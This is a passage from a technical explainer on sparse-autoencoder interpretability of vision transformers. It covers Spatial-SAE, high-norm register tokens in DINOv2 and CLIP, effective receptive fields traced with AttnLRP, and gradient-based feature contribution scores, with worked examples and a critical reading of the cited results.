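The independence assumption is wrong for photographs, where grass usually borders more grass. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours also explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image, so the layout carries information beyond what patches share by coming from one image. Nearby patches also had more similar activations than distant ones, from the first layer to the last.

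### How Spatial-SAE works

Spatial-SAE, the alternative that Mencattini and colleagues propose, gives each patch two lists of feature activations. The smooth code is for content that the patch shares with its neighbours, such as lawn. The innovation code is for whatever is particular to that patch, such as a thin pole in front of the lawn. In the TopK version, with 16 active features per patch, the model processes a patch as follows:

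1. It collects the activations of the patches within two steps on the grid, of which there are 12 away from the edges.
2. It encodes their average and uses the result as an attention query, which determines how much weight each neighbour gets. It combines the encoded neighbours and keeps the 14 strongest features. These are the smooth code, $s_i$.
3. It reconstructs an activation from the smooth code and subtracts this from the patch's real activation.
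4. It encodes the remainder and keeps the two strongest features. These are the innovation code, $r_i$.
5. It adds the reconstructions from the two codes together.

The patch's own activation isn't used until step 3, so the smooth code is predicted from the patch's surroundings. Each code has its own part of the dictionary, with 2,688 features for the smooth code and 384 for the innovation code.

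Training adds a penalty to the reconstruction error. Leaving out constant factors, it is

$$\mu \left[ \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2 + \kappa \sum_i \lVert r_i \rVert^2 - \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert^2 \right]$$

where $(i,j)$ runs over pairs of neighbouring patches and $\mu$ sets the strength. The term with $s$ is small when neighbours have similar smooth codes. In the toy image, it is 2 for the whole lawn and 4 for the split one, so training now favours the whole lawn. The terms with $r$ work the other way and favour innovation features that differ sharply between neighbours. The constant $\kappa$ is just large enough to keep those terms from becoming negative. Without it, training could lower the loss forever by making the innovation codes larger.

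### Tests on artificial data

Nobody knows the true features of a real vision model, so the researchers also built artificial activations from 256 known concepts on a 16 × 16 grid. Some concepts covered broad, connected areas, and others appeared in small clusters. For each type of SAE, the researchers compared the spatial version with the standard one 300 times. The table shows how often the spatial version did better.

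| Measure | TopK and BatchTopK (each) | JumpReLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the true concepts (MCC) | 100% | 98.7% | 85.7% |
| Less mixing of concepts | 100% | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Right features on the right patches (F1) | 100% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Reconstruction | 0% | 100% | 0% |

These win rates probably overstate how well the method would do on a real model. In the artificial tests, Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of the activations separately, while the standard SAE received only their sum, which is all a real model provides. With TopK, having the separate parts was enough to beat the standard SAE in 98–99% of 159 configurations, even without the penalty. Adding the penalty at the lowest strength tested improved the results further in 91–96% of configurations, depending on the measure. At the highest strength, this fell to 64–79%.

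### Results on DINOv2

For real activations, Mencattini and colleagues used the last layer of a Base-size DINOv2 and the labelled scenes of ADE20K. They report two main scores:

- **Normalised F1** measures how well single features find labelled classes. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, here counting every patch where the feature fires at all. The researchers took the best feature for each class and divided its F1 by that of a linear classifier trained on the labels. A score of 100 would mean that single features did as well as the classifier. False alarms count only in images that contain the class, so a lawn feature that also fired on snooker tables might lose nothing.
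- **Region coherence** compares pairs of patches that are equally far apart. It is the average similarity of their feature activations when both are in the same labelled region, minus the average when they are in different regions, multiplied by 100.

With TopK and 16 active features, Spatial-SAE raised normalised F1 from 57.5 to 65.4 and region coherence from 15.5 to 25.9. For the other three SAE types, normalised F1 rose by 4 to 5 points. In a blind rating, a language model also scored the spatial versions' maps higher for covering the object and for keeping to one theme.

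However, reconstruction was much worse, with explained variance falling from 70.4% to 52.4%. The loss was greatest in fine detail, meaning patterns that change quickly from patch to patch. The standard SAE's explained variance was 0.37 higher for these patterns, compared with 0.11 higher for patterns that change slowly. This may be a good trade for someone who wants to outline ceilings and lawns, but it looks worse for a biologist searching butterfly wings for small markings.

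The researchers also varied the number of active features, which makes it possible to compare the two SAEs at the same level of reconstruction:

| Active features per patch (TopK) | Standard: explained variance | Standard: normalised F1 | Spatial: explained variance | Spatial: normalised F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0 | 45.1% | 67.0 |
| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5 | 52.4% | 65.4 |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6 | 61.1% | 61.0 |
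| 256 | 91.2% | 48.0 | 69.1% | 57.3 |

Spatial-SAE needs 64 active features to explain as much variance as a standard SAE does with 8, and its F1 is then only 3 points higher. This lead disappears at about 70% explained variance, so much of the F1 improvement seems to come from less accurate reconstruction. But a standard SAE can't get the same improvement by using fewer features, since its F1 never rose above 58.0 at the sparsity levels tested.

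### Does smoothing reveal structure or impose it?

The smooth code takes 14 of a patch's 16 features from its neighbours alone, so a feature can fire on a patch whose own activation contains no trace of it. When Spatial-SAE fills a hole in a lawn feature's map, the model might represent lawn at that patch, or the feature might fire there only because the surrounding patches contain lawn.

Region coherence can't settle the question because it measures nearly the same thing that the penalty rewards. Raising the penalty to its highest strength increased median coherence by a further 16 points but lowered normalised F1 by 43, making the maps much less accurate.

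The F1 results are better evidence because the labels were not used in training. The researchers chose the penalty's strength and the split between smooth and innovation features using F1 on ADE20K, which could have inflated the gain there. However, with the same settings, normalised F1 still rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points on COCO-Stuff, a different labelled dataset.

Two control experiments also suggest that the gain doesn't come from blurring alone. One used a version of Spatial-SAE that computes the smooth code from the patch's own activation. Adding the penalty to this version raised normalised F1 by a median of 6.5 points and lowered explained variance by only 5.5. Predicting the smooth code from neighbours instead added about 2 more points and helped in only 71% of comparisons, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on this prediction. The other control smoothed all the features and had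 no innovation code. At the penalty strength the researchers chose, its normalised F1 was 6.1 points lower on average than with both codes, but the difference nearly vanished when they increased the penalty tenfold.

Still, all of this measures agreement with regions that people drew. DINOv2 might represent a cat's head and body quite differently, in which case a feature that covered the whole cat would match the label better but describe the model less accurately. Explained variance is the only one of these scores that compares the features with the model's activations, and it got worse even for slowly changing patterns. I would therefore treat Spatial-SAE as a better tool for finding regions that people recognise, but not yet as a more faithful description of DINOv2.

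### Background patches that store global information

Some stray patches come from the vision model itself, so better SAE training can't remove them. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues measured the norms (lengths) of the patch tokens that the largest DINOv2 model outputs. Most norms were below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. The high-norm tokens were mostly in areas where a patch looks like its neighbours, such as a uniform background. They began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and appeared only after a third of the training run.

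To find out what the tokens contained, the researchers trained simple linear models to predict various things from a single token:

| Prediction from one token | Normal patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the grid (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

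A high-norm token contains less information about its own patch than a normal token, but much more about the image as a whole. For classifying aircraft, it is nearly as informative as the class token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store global information.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, to fewer than ten neurons in the MLP block of layer 6. These neurons had consistently large activations on high-norm patches. By changing where such neurons fired, the researchers could move the high norms to any patches, even ones forming the shape of a heart. Switching the neurons off entirely reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, which shows that the model does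 need the stored information.

An SAE trained on patch tokens also has to reconstruct the high-norm ones, so a feature for airliners could fire on an empty patch of sky where the model has stored the information that the picture shows an airliner. (Attention can also carry evidence between ordinary patches.) The map would accurately record where the feature fired, but it would mislead anyone who expected the airliner to be there. Storing information about the whole image in such patches may also explain why the CLIP features described earlier jump to other patches when the crop shifts by one patch.

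High-norm tokens can also distort SAE training. If a token's norm is ten times that of the others and the SAE reconstructs it with the same relative error, its squared error is 100 times as large. Unless researchers rescale the tokens first, a few background patches can strongly influence which features the SAE learns.

Not every model has high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the Small and Base versions of DINOv2 don't have them, but found them in small versions of OpenCLIP and of DeiT3, a model trained on labels. Size therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model has them, and anyone who trains an SAE on a CLIP-style model should check the norms first. Attention maps can't replace this check, because some tokens receive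 a lot of attention without having a high norm.

### Registers

Darcet and colleagues propose adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input so that the model can store global information there instead of in patch tokens. Like the class token, registers don't correspond to any part of the image. The model discards them at the end. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. In a test with one register, the register predicted aircraft types about as well as the high-norm patches had before (71.1% versus 73.3%). An algorithm that finds objects from DINOv2's patch tokens also improved, locating an object correctly in 55.4% of images instead of 35.3%.

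Adding registers normally requires retraining the model from scratch. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by adding one blank token to an already trained model and moving the high norms onto it, which removes the outliers from the patch tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. This could be useful before training an SAE on a model without registers.

Feature maps can have holes or stray patches even in models with registers. The DINOv2 model in the Spatial-SAE experiments had four registers, so high-norm patches are unlikely to explain the holes in its standard SAE maps. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) describes a further problem in models trained on labels or captions. Their training matches only the class token to the label or caption, and patches outside the main object can end up with high scores for that label or caption.

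### What SAEs found in these tokens

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on register tokens and high-norm patch tokens from layer 8 of DINOv2 Small. The registers came from a version of the model that has them, and the high-norm patches came from a version that doesn't. A vision-language model then described the image patches that activated each feature most. It tended to describe high-level concepts for register features, and mostly texture and background for high-norm patch features. The researchers suggest that high-norm tokens act as a "texture sink", which keeps such information away from the rest of the image.

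This result may not contradict the finding that high-norm tokens store global information, because the study may not have examined real high-norm tokens. The researchers took the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norms, a share that comes from the largest DINOv2. This method selects tokens even when none has an unusually high norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no distinct high-norm group in the Small model's final layer. Its highest-norm tokens were not in plain areas, and they predicted the ImageNet class barely better than other patches did (57.0% versus 55.6%). In the largest model, the same comparison gave 68.3% versus 50.0%.

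Varma and colleagues also set the five most active features to zero and measured how much the model's representation of the image changed. Its cosine similarity to the original fell by 48.17% for register features and by 0.31% for features from high-norm patches. They conclude that register features are about 150 times more important for keeping the representation stable.

However, removing the five *least* active register features lowered the similarity by almost as much, 47.05%, so the result is weak evidence of what particular features do. Varma and colleagues attribute the drop to the registers as a group. Replacing one of the four registers with its average value had almost no effect, but replacing two lowered the similarity by about 0.50. They suggest the model can still work with one register missing but not with two.

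The similar results may have simpler explanations. One caption in the paper gives the SAEs six active features per token, although the methods section describes a different type of SAE. If six is right, four of a token's five strongest active features are also among its five weakest. The test also replaces the register tokens with the SAE's reconstructions, whose cosine similarity to the originals was only about 0.63. Some of the damage could come from this replacement rather than from removing features.

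Fel and colleagues got a different result for registers. Their SAE covered all the tokens of a Base-size DINOv2 with four registers. Hundreds of the SAE's features fired only on registers, while just one fired only on the class token. The register features they inspected, described earlier, track properties of the whole image rather than objects.

Both accounts of registers could be right. Fel and colleagues looked at features that fire *only* on registers, which would exclude a feature for dogs if it also fired on patches that show dogs. An SAE trained only on registers would include that feature. The studies also used models of different sizes. But the evidence for high-level concepts in registers is weaker, because it relies on descriptions of image patches, and a register doesn't correspond to any patch.

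## Does the patch where a feature fires show what made it fire?

In the early layers of a vision transformer, the patch where a feature fires usually shows what made it fire. In later layers, a feature can fire on a patch whose own content contributed little to the activation, because attention has moved information there from another part of the image. Researchers can look for the source by tracing the activation back to the image, or by hiding parts of the image and checking whether the feature still fires.

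### How evidence moves between patches

An SAE computes a feature's activation at a patch from that patch's token alone, but by a late layer, attention has added information from many other tokens to that token. If each of 22 blocks replaced 10% of a token with material from other tokens, only about a tenth of the original would remain. Real blocks add to a token instead of replacing part of it, and some tokens take in much more than others, so this example only illustrates how small exchanges build up.

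*UniRefiner* (2026), which covers CLIP, DINOv2 and three other models, describes three kinds of patch token whose contents don't match their location:

- **Global proxy** tokens hold information about the whole scene, as high-norm background tokens do.
- **Attention hijackee** tokens take most of their content from more informative neighbours. A dog feature could fire on one just outside the dog's outline.
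- **Fixed pattern** tokens hardly change between unrelated images. A feature could fire on one whatever the photograph shows.

Training on one label or caption per image does little to prevent this. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* proposes that models trained this way learn to represent the whole image partly through background patches, which it calls "lazy aggregation". *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) offers a similar hypothesis and measures how often the patch most similar to the class token lies inside the box around the main object. This happens more often in shallow layers than in deep ones, which suggests that information about the object spreads out as it passes through the network.

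### Tracing an activation back to the image

Han and colleagues call their tracing method Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). It produces a feature's effective receptive field (ERF) in four steps:

1. Run the image through the model and the SAE. Choose a feature and a token where it fires, usually the one with the highest activation. The activation there, $z_k$, is the target.
2. Pass $z_k$ back through the SAE's encoder. The encoder computes $z_k$ by adding up weighted entries of the token's vector, so each entry can receive relevance in proportion to what it added.
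3. Pass the relevance back through the transformer with AttnLRP, one layer at a time. At each attention block, some of the relevance moves to the tokens that supplied information.
4. Combine the relevance that reaches each input patch $p$ into one score, $A(p \mid z_k, I)$.

The ERF of feature $k$ on image $I$ is the full set of scores:

$$\text{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\ A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\}$$

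In the kingfisher example, the bill feature's activation of 3.0 at the water patch would break down into 1.8 from the bill, 0.75 from the head, 0.3 from the water itself and 0.15 from the branch.

For example, a CLIP feature that Han and colleagues named "Despair" fires most strongly on a patch of background floor in one photograph, while its ERF highlights some spilled pills. The activation map alone would not draw attention to the pills.

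Han and colleagues also write that this feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. An ERF can't establish that by itself. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 when both are in the picture, and half of the relevance goes to each. If the feature needs both, removing either one would reduce the activation to 0. If it adds their contributions, removing one would leave an activation of 2. The ERF could look the same in both cases, so testing the claim requires covering the pills or the face and running the model again.

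The final step can also hide whether a patch raised or lowered a feature's activation. AttnLRP gives each patch many scores, one for each entry of its vector. In their 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues combine these scores by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. A patch with scores of 2 and −2 then gets a combined score of 2.8, although the two add up to zero. A patch that lowered the activation can therefore look as bright as one that raised it.

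### Counting to three

Kim and colleagues use the same tracing method in a larger framework that also links concepts across layers. They renamed the map an *instance-specific* effective receptive field (iERF), because older work used "effective receptive field" for the region that generally influences a unit, whatever the image. Their examples suggest that the map is most useful for abstract features.

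Feature 14 in layer 22, for instance, fires at seemingly arbitrary places. Its ERF highlights three round objects in one photograph, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim and colleagues conclude that the feature stands for "three". That is reasonable, but a handful of maps can fit several labels. Photographs of two, three and four similar objects would test the label better, since a feature for "three" should respond less to two or four.

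Another feature, in layer 20, fires in scenes with armoured knights. The activation map does not show whether it responds to the knights or to the scenery that tends to surround them. The ERF concentrates on the metal of the armour.

ERFs are also useful for features of the class token, which have no activation map. One such feature activates most strongly on green images, and its ERF covers green areas throughout the image.

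### Restoring the image patch by patch

To test the maps, Han and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers. They trained one Matryoshka SAE per layer on 500 million patches from ImageNet photographs, using the same settings for every layer. They then ran insertion tests, in which they added patches back to a blank image and tracked the feature's activation.

Restoring patches in ERF order generally recovered the feature's activation faster than restoring them in order of activation. The gain was modest for features that respond to the content of the patch where they fire. Han and colleagues plot the results as curves but don't give the numbers in the text, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

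Activation ranking is a weak baseline, though. If a feature fires on the floor because of pills elsewhere, ranking by activation will restore the floor patches first and do badly. Comparing different ways of computing the ERF is more informative. AttnLRP did best, closely followed by Integrated Gradients. Plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates each patch's effect by hiding many random combinations of patches, did worse.

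### How many features fire away from their evidence?

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. They labeled a feature non-local if the patches where it fired most strongly didn't match its ERF. Before layer 9, non-local features were rare and fired only on the class token. They were much more common in later layers, peaking at about 14% in layer 22.

These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 100 features per layer. If the 100 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 14% would run from about 9% to 22%, and a layer where the researchers found no non-local features could still have up to about 4%. The rise from the early layers to layer 22 is therefore probably real, but differences of a few percentage points between late layers could be due to chance.

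The first 100 features are also not a random sample, because Matryoshka training tends to put general features at the front of the list. The count includes the feature for "three" (number 14) but not the one for "Despair" (number 6,824). The share among the remaining features could be higher or lower.

The interval doesn't capture two further problems with the count. Whether two maps match is a matter of judgement, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. The count also depends on the ERFs being correct, so a bad ERF could make an ordinary feature look non-local.

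Still, if we take the count at face value, about six in seven features fired on or near their evidence even in the worst layer. An activation map therefore gives a sensible first guess about what made a feature fire, but it is not a safe basis for naming a feature in a late layer.

### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

Counting non-local features can understate the problem, because a few of them may matter a great deal to the output. For example, Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2, which fire around the main object but not on it. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, an Elsewhere feature was among the three most important for classification. Importance was measured as the feature's average activation multiplied by the weight that a linear classifier gives to its direction.

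To find out whether these features simply detect background, Fel and colleagues used RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and measures the feature's activation each time. The score of location $i$ is the average activation over all the masks $m$ that leave it visible:

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\right]$$

Here $x \odot m$ is the masked image and $f$ gives the feature's activation. Suppose a feature's activation is 1 when the rabbit is visible and 0 otherwise, and each mask has a 50% chance of hiding the rabbit. The rabbit's location scores 1. A location in the grass scores about 0.5, because the rabbit is visible in about half of the masks that leave that location uncovered.

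Across 8,000 masked versions of each image, the highest scores were on the rabbit, even though the feature fired on the grass around it. The feature stopped firing when the rabbit was hidden, so the rabbit makes it fire.

Fel and colleagues interpret this as a kind of negation, in which the feature marks a patch as "not the object" while the object is elsewhere in the image. They also mention a simpler possibility, that the model spreads evidence about the object over the background. This could help a classifier that averages all the patch tokens, as theirs does, because the background patches would then contribute evidence too.

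The simpler explanation has to account for why the feature doesn't fire on the object itself. The SAE might be the cause, because it used an average of only eight features per token. On the rabbit's own patches, features for ears and fur may already reconstruct the information that a rabbit is present, leaving no need for a separate feature. In that case, the information would be everywhere in the image, and the gap would come from how the SAE encodes it. Researchers could check by projecting the original tokens, both on the rabbit and around it, onto the Elsewhere feature's direction. If the projections are just as large on the rabbit, the feature isn't a negation.

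### Other maps that start from a feature

Other researchers have also adapted saliency methods by replacing the class score with a feature's activation. The resulting maps look alike but don't all show the same thing.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, adapts Grad-CAM into a method called Grad-FAM. The SAE in the vision transformer experiments takes the final class token of a Base-size model as input. Grad-FAM computes one weight for each entry of the token vectors at some earlier layer, and then a score for each patch:

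$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p} \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial F_{p,c}}, \qquad M_p = \left| \sum_c \beta_c F_{p,c} \right|$$

$F_{p,c}$ is entry $c$ of the token at patch $p$, and $P$ is the number of patches. Flovik takes the absolute value because this SAE's activations can be negative, so strong influence in either direction counts as important. Like Kim and colleagues' scores, the map doesn't distinguish evidence for a feature from evidence against it.

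Grad-FAM also shows only which *tokens* at the chosen layer influenced the feature, and those tokens may already hold information from elsewhere in the image. In the kingfisher picture, it could highlight the water for the same reason the activation map does. Choosing an earlier layer reduces this problem but leaves more of the network between the tokens and the feature, and averaged gradients may be a poor summary of how one affects the other.

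Flovik's evidence for vision transformers consists of example maps, which highlight a church for a church feature and a spaniel for a spaniel feature. The maps are plausible, but a map of the whole class score would probably highlight the same objects, so we learn little from them about the individual features.

In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) train one dictionary for three encoders: a DINO model, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder. The encoders have to use the same features for an image and its caption, so feature 279, for example, responds to cats in all three. The researchers make maps with TransMM, which combines attention weights with gradients. They can compute a map for a single feature, for the sum of several features for one class, or for the match between the feature activations of an image and those of a text. The last option lets them search for a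 named object with DINO, which has no text encoder of its own.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested the maps on COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. They scored them by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area shared by the map and the object by the total area the two cover together.

| Target of the map | Model | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Match between image and text features | DINO | 0.143 |
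| Match between image and text features | CLIP | 0.138 |
| Sum of the features for the class | DINO | 0.137 |
| Sum of the features for the class | CLIP | 0.131 |
| Ordinary CLIP similarity, without an SAE | CLIP | 0.157 |

The feature-based maps come close to ordinary CLIP similarity, which is impressive for DINO. But all of these scores are low. DETR, an object detection model, reached 0.305 in the same test.

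A map can score low and still represent the feature accurately. The test measures whether the map covers the object, but a feature for buses may also depend on the road. An accurate map of that feature would include the road and score lower as a result. An insertion test, like the one Han and colleagues used, is better suited to finding what made a feature fire.

### How far to trust an ERF

Errors in an attribution method carry over to the ERF it produces. AttnLRP divides relevance by fixed rules, and other reasonable rules would give different maps. In Han and colleagues' comparison, for example, four methods produced rankings of different quality for the same features. An insertion test can show that one ranking is better than another, but the best of the four could still be wrong about a particular image.

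The insertion test also uses mostly blank images. Both rankings are tested on them, so the comparison is still useful, but it may not be entirely fair. A few neighbouring patches on a blank background can look like an object in a studio photograph, while scattered patches look like nothing in the training data. If ERFs tend to pick out connected regions, they could score higher without being better at finding the patches that made the feature fire.

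Insertion also tests only whether some patches are *enough* to make the feature fire. If an image contains two piles of pills and either would be enough, restoring one pile brings the activation back, and the test doesn't show that the other pile matters. Deleting patches would show this, because the feature would keep firing until both piles were gone.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a way to make changes that people can inspect. For a feature of the class token, the method uses gradients to find the patch features that support it. It then alters the patch vectors and uses a separately trained decoder to turn them back into a complete image instead of a mostly blank one. But the decoder may add details of its own, so a change in the image isn't always a change in what the feature responds to.

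The strongest reason to believe that features fire away from the content that triggers them is that methods with different weaknesses all support this. CaFE depends on AttnLRP's rules. RISE doesn't, but it shows the model partly hidden images. Ro and colleagues used shifted crops, which involve neither, and still found CLIP features that jump to other patches when the content stays the same. This agreement doesn't prove that any single ERF is correct.

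Kim and colleagues seem to have become more cautious too. They kept the acronym but changed "Causal Feature Explanation" to "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation", and they say their framework doesn't formally identify causes. An ERF is better understood as a guess about the cause. A researcher can check it by covering the highlighted region with part of another photograph, then doing the same to a region of equal size elsewhere. If the ERF is right, covering the highlighted region should lower the activation much more than covering the other one. An ERF takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, and the check adds two forward passes, compared with 8,000 for each of Fel and colleagues' RISE maps.

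## Which features drove the prediction for this image?

A feature can fire strongly and still have little effect on the prediction, as the bill feature does at the water patch in the kingfisher example. Patch features after CLIP's final layer contribute exactly zero, however strongly they fire, because CLIP uses only the class token from that point on.

Class-token features can differ in the same way, though less sharply. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *From Attribution to Action* in which CLIP has to recognise people's jobs. A feature for women has an activation of 3.3 and a contribution of 7.1 (on the scale their software uses), while another feature has an activation of 4.3 and a contribution of 20.6. The second feature fires only 1.3 times as strongly but contributes 2.9 times as much.

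### From switching a feature off to a gradient

Measuring a feature's contribution $R_j$ by ablation takes one extra run of the model per feature. Dreyer and colleagues avoid these runs by treating the output $y$ as linear in the feature's activation $a_j$. Under this assumption, setting the activation to zero lowers the output by the activation times the slope, so they estimate the contribution as $a_j\,\partial y/\partial a_j$.

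A single backward pass gives the slopes for all the features. The resulting estimate is exact if the rest of the model is linear, as when a linear classifier is applied directly to the token. There is less reason to trust it when more nonlinear steps lie between the feature and the output.

The method comes from language model research, where researchers call it attribution patching and can compare the activation with any reference value, not just zero. Zero is a natural choice for a feature that rarely fires, but less so for one that is nearly always on. For example, in an SAE that Dreyer and colleagues trained on photographs of skin lesions, a feature for red hues has a mean activation of 1.17 and a standard deviation of 0.65, so setting it to zero puts it almost two standard deviations below its mean.

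Their main experiments used TopK SAEs with 30,000 features, 64 of them active per image, trained on CLIP's class token after the last block. Only a LayerNorm, a matrix multiplication and the comparison with the text remain after that, so exact ablation of all 64 features would also take little compute. The gradient saves much more compute when the SAE is in an earlier layer.

### The contribution score in CLIP

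CLIP's output is the cosine similarity between the image vector $x$ and a text vector $t$. Leaving out LayerNorm for the moment, a small increase in $a_j$ does two things. It pushes $x$ in the direction $v_j$, which raises the similarity if $v_j$ points towards the text. It also changes the length of $x$, and the cosine divides by that length. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives one term for each effect:

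$$a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = a_j\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\Big(\cos(v_j,t) - y\,\cos(v_j,x)\Big)$$

The actual model has LayerNorm and a projection matrix between the class token and the comparison. If $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{v}_j$ are the image vector and the feature's direction after both steps, and $\mu$ is the average of a vector's entries, the formula becomes

$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j\rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x}\rVert}\,\frac{\lVert v_j-\mu_{v_j}\rVert}{\lVert x-\mu_x\rVert}\,\Big(\cos(\tilde{v}_j,t) - y\,\cos(\tilde{v}_j,\tilde{x})\Big)$$

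This version assumes that the constant LayerNorm adds at the end is small enough to ignore. Only the formula depends on this assumption, because software can compute the gradient without it.

The first term in the large brackets, $\cos(\tilde{v}_j,t)$, is a score that researchers already used by itself, called Logit Lens. It measures how well a feature's direction matches the text, as if that feature were the only thing in the image. It doesn't depend on the image, so for a given caption, a feature gets the same score in every photograph. The contribution score also takes into account the feature's strength in this image and subtracts a correction term. The correction is large when the similarity is already high and the feature makes up much of the image vector.

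### A worked example

Suppose an image vector consists of two features, with no LayerNorm, bias or reconstruction error. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 3, and feature 2 has the direction (0, 1) and an activation of 4. The image vector is then (3, 4), with a length of 5. If the text vector is (1, 0), its cosine similarity with the image vector is 3/5 = 0.6.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
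|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 4 |
| Logit Lens | 1 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient | 3/5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = +0.384 | 4/5 × (0 − 0.6 × 0.8) = −0.384 |
| True ablation | 0.6 − 0 = +0.6 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 |

Feature 2 is the more active of the two, but it lowers the score. Without it, the image vector would be (3, 0), which points in exactly the same direction as the text vector. Logit Lens doesn't capture this effect because it gives feature 2 a score of 0, and multiplying that score by the activation still gives 4 × 0 = 0.

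The gradient estimate has the correct sign for both features, but it is much closer to the true effect for feature 2 than for feature 1. As feature 1 decreases from 3 to 0, the slope of the similarity rises from 0.128 to 0.25, so a straight-line estimate based on the initial slope underestimates the drop in similarity.

A feature can therefore have a negative contribution in CLIP without being evidence against the caption. Feature 2 is unrelated to the text, but it lowers the similarity by adding to the length of the image vector. In a photograph of a dog on a beach, a strong sand feature could lower the similarity to "dog" in the same way.

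A feature that matches the caption can still lower the similarity score. For example, an image might have two perpendicular features, one with an activation of 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with the text, and the other with an activation of 2 and a cosine of 0.9. The similarity between image and text is then 0.47. Activation times Logit Lens ranks the stronger feature first, by 3.0 to 1.8. Activation times gradient gives the stronger feature −0.16 and the weaker one +0.16. Ablation agrees with these signs, since removing the stronger feature raises the similarity to 0.9 and removing the weaker one lowers it to 0.3.

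### Why the scores can't be read as shares

In both examples, the gradient scores add up to zero. This follows from the geometry of cosine similarity. Doubling every activation doubles the length of the image vector but doesn't change its angle to the text, so the similarity stays the same. If scaling all the activations together has no effect, the separate effects have to cancel:

$$\sum_j a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = 0$$

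In the real model, the sum also includes the constant $b$ and the SAE's reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. The result still holds with LayerNorm, because LayerNorm also removes the length of its input. The feature scores therefore add up to minus the total contribution of $b$ and $\varepsilon$, which is unrelated to how high the similarity is.

In CLIP, the contributions are useful for ranking features and for seeing whether each one raises or lowers the score. They aren't shares of the score, so dividing 0.384 by 0.6 doesn't show that feature 1 accounts for 64% of it. The true ablation effects aren't shares either, since they add up to 0.2, not 0.6. Shares make more sense for a linear classifier, whose score is a sum with one term per feature.

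They also describe the image's similarity to a single caption, whereas CLIP predicts by choosing between several. Suppose a second caption has a cosine of 0.5 with feature 1 and 0 with feature 2. The image's similarity is 0.6 to the first caption and 0.3 to the second. Removing feature 2 raises these similarities to 1 and 0.5. Feature 2 has a large negative contribution to both, but CLIP chooses the first caption with or without it, and only its confidence changes. An explanation of why CLIP chose "nurse" over "doctor" should attribute the difference between the two similarities to features.

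### Testing the rankings

Dreyer and colleagues tested the scores on CLIP ViT-L/14 with 100 ImageNet classes and 50 images per class, using the class name as the text. The deletion test removed the ten highest-ranked features one after another, and the insertion test began with all features at zero. They compared six rankings:

- activation × gradient
- activation × Logit Lens
- Logit Lens alone
- activation alone (which they call "energy")
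- Integrated Gradients, here averaging the gradient over ten steps
- a random order of the active features

The gradient-based rankings did best overall. Activation × gradient produced the largest drop in deletion and the fastest recovery in insertion, although Integrated Gradients tended to overtake it once many features had been removed. This makes sense because activation × gradient uses the gradient at the complete image, which becomes less relevant with each feature removed. With ten steps, Integrated Gradients takes about ten times as much computation as activation × gradient.

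Activation × Logit Lens was about as good as the gradient methods in deletion, but often worse in insertion. It differs from the gradient methods by the correction term, which Dreyer and colleagues suggest matters most in the first insertion steps. When only a few features are present, each makes up a large part of the image vector, so restoring a strong feature that barely matches the text does more harm than it would with 64 features present.

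Logit Lens alone did worse. Ranking by activation was also unreliable, and in the two largest models, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, it gave odd results at the first step. Dreyer and colleagues take this as a sign that some highly active features contribute nothing to the similarity or even lower it, as feature 2 does in the worked example.

Another experiment averaged the scores over many images and deleted the same features from every image of a class. This worked when the averages came from images of that class. When they came from 500 random images, every ranking that depends on the images became much worse, and Logit Lens did best. This is probably because features for a particular bird hardly ever fire in random photographs, so their average contribution is close to zero. Logit Lens doesn't have this problem because it never uses the images. It may be the better choice for someone who has a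 caption but no suitable pictures.

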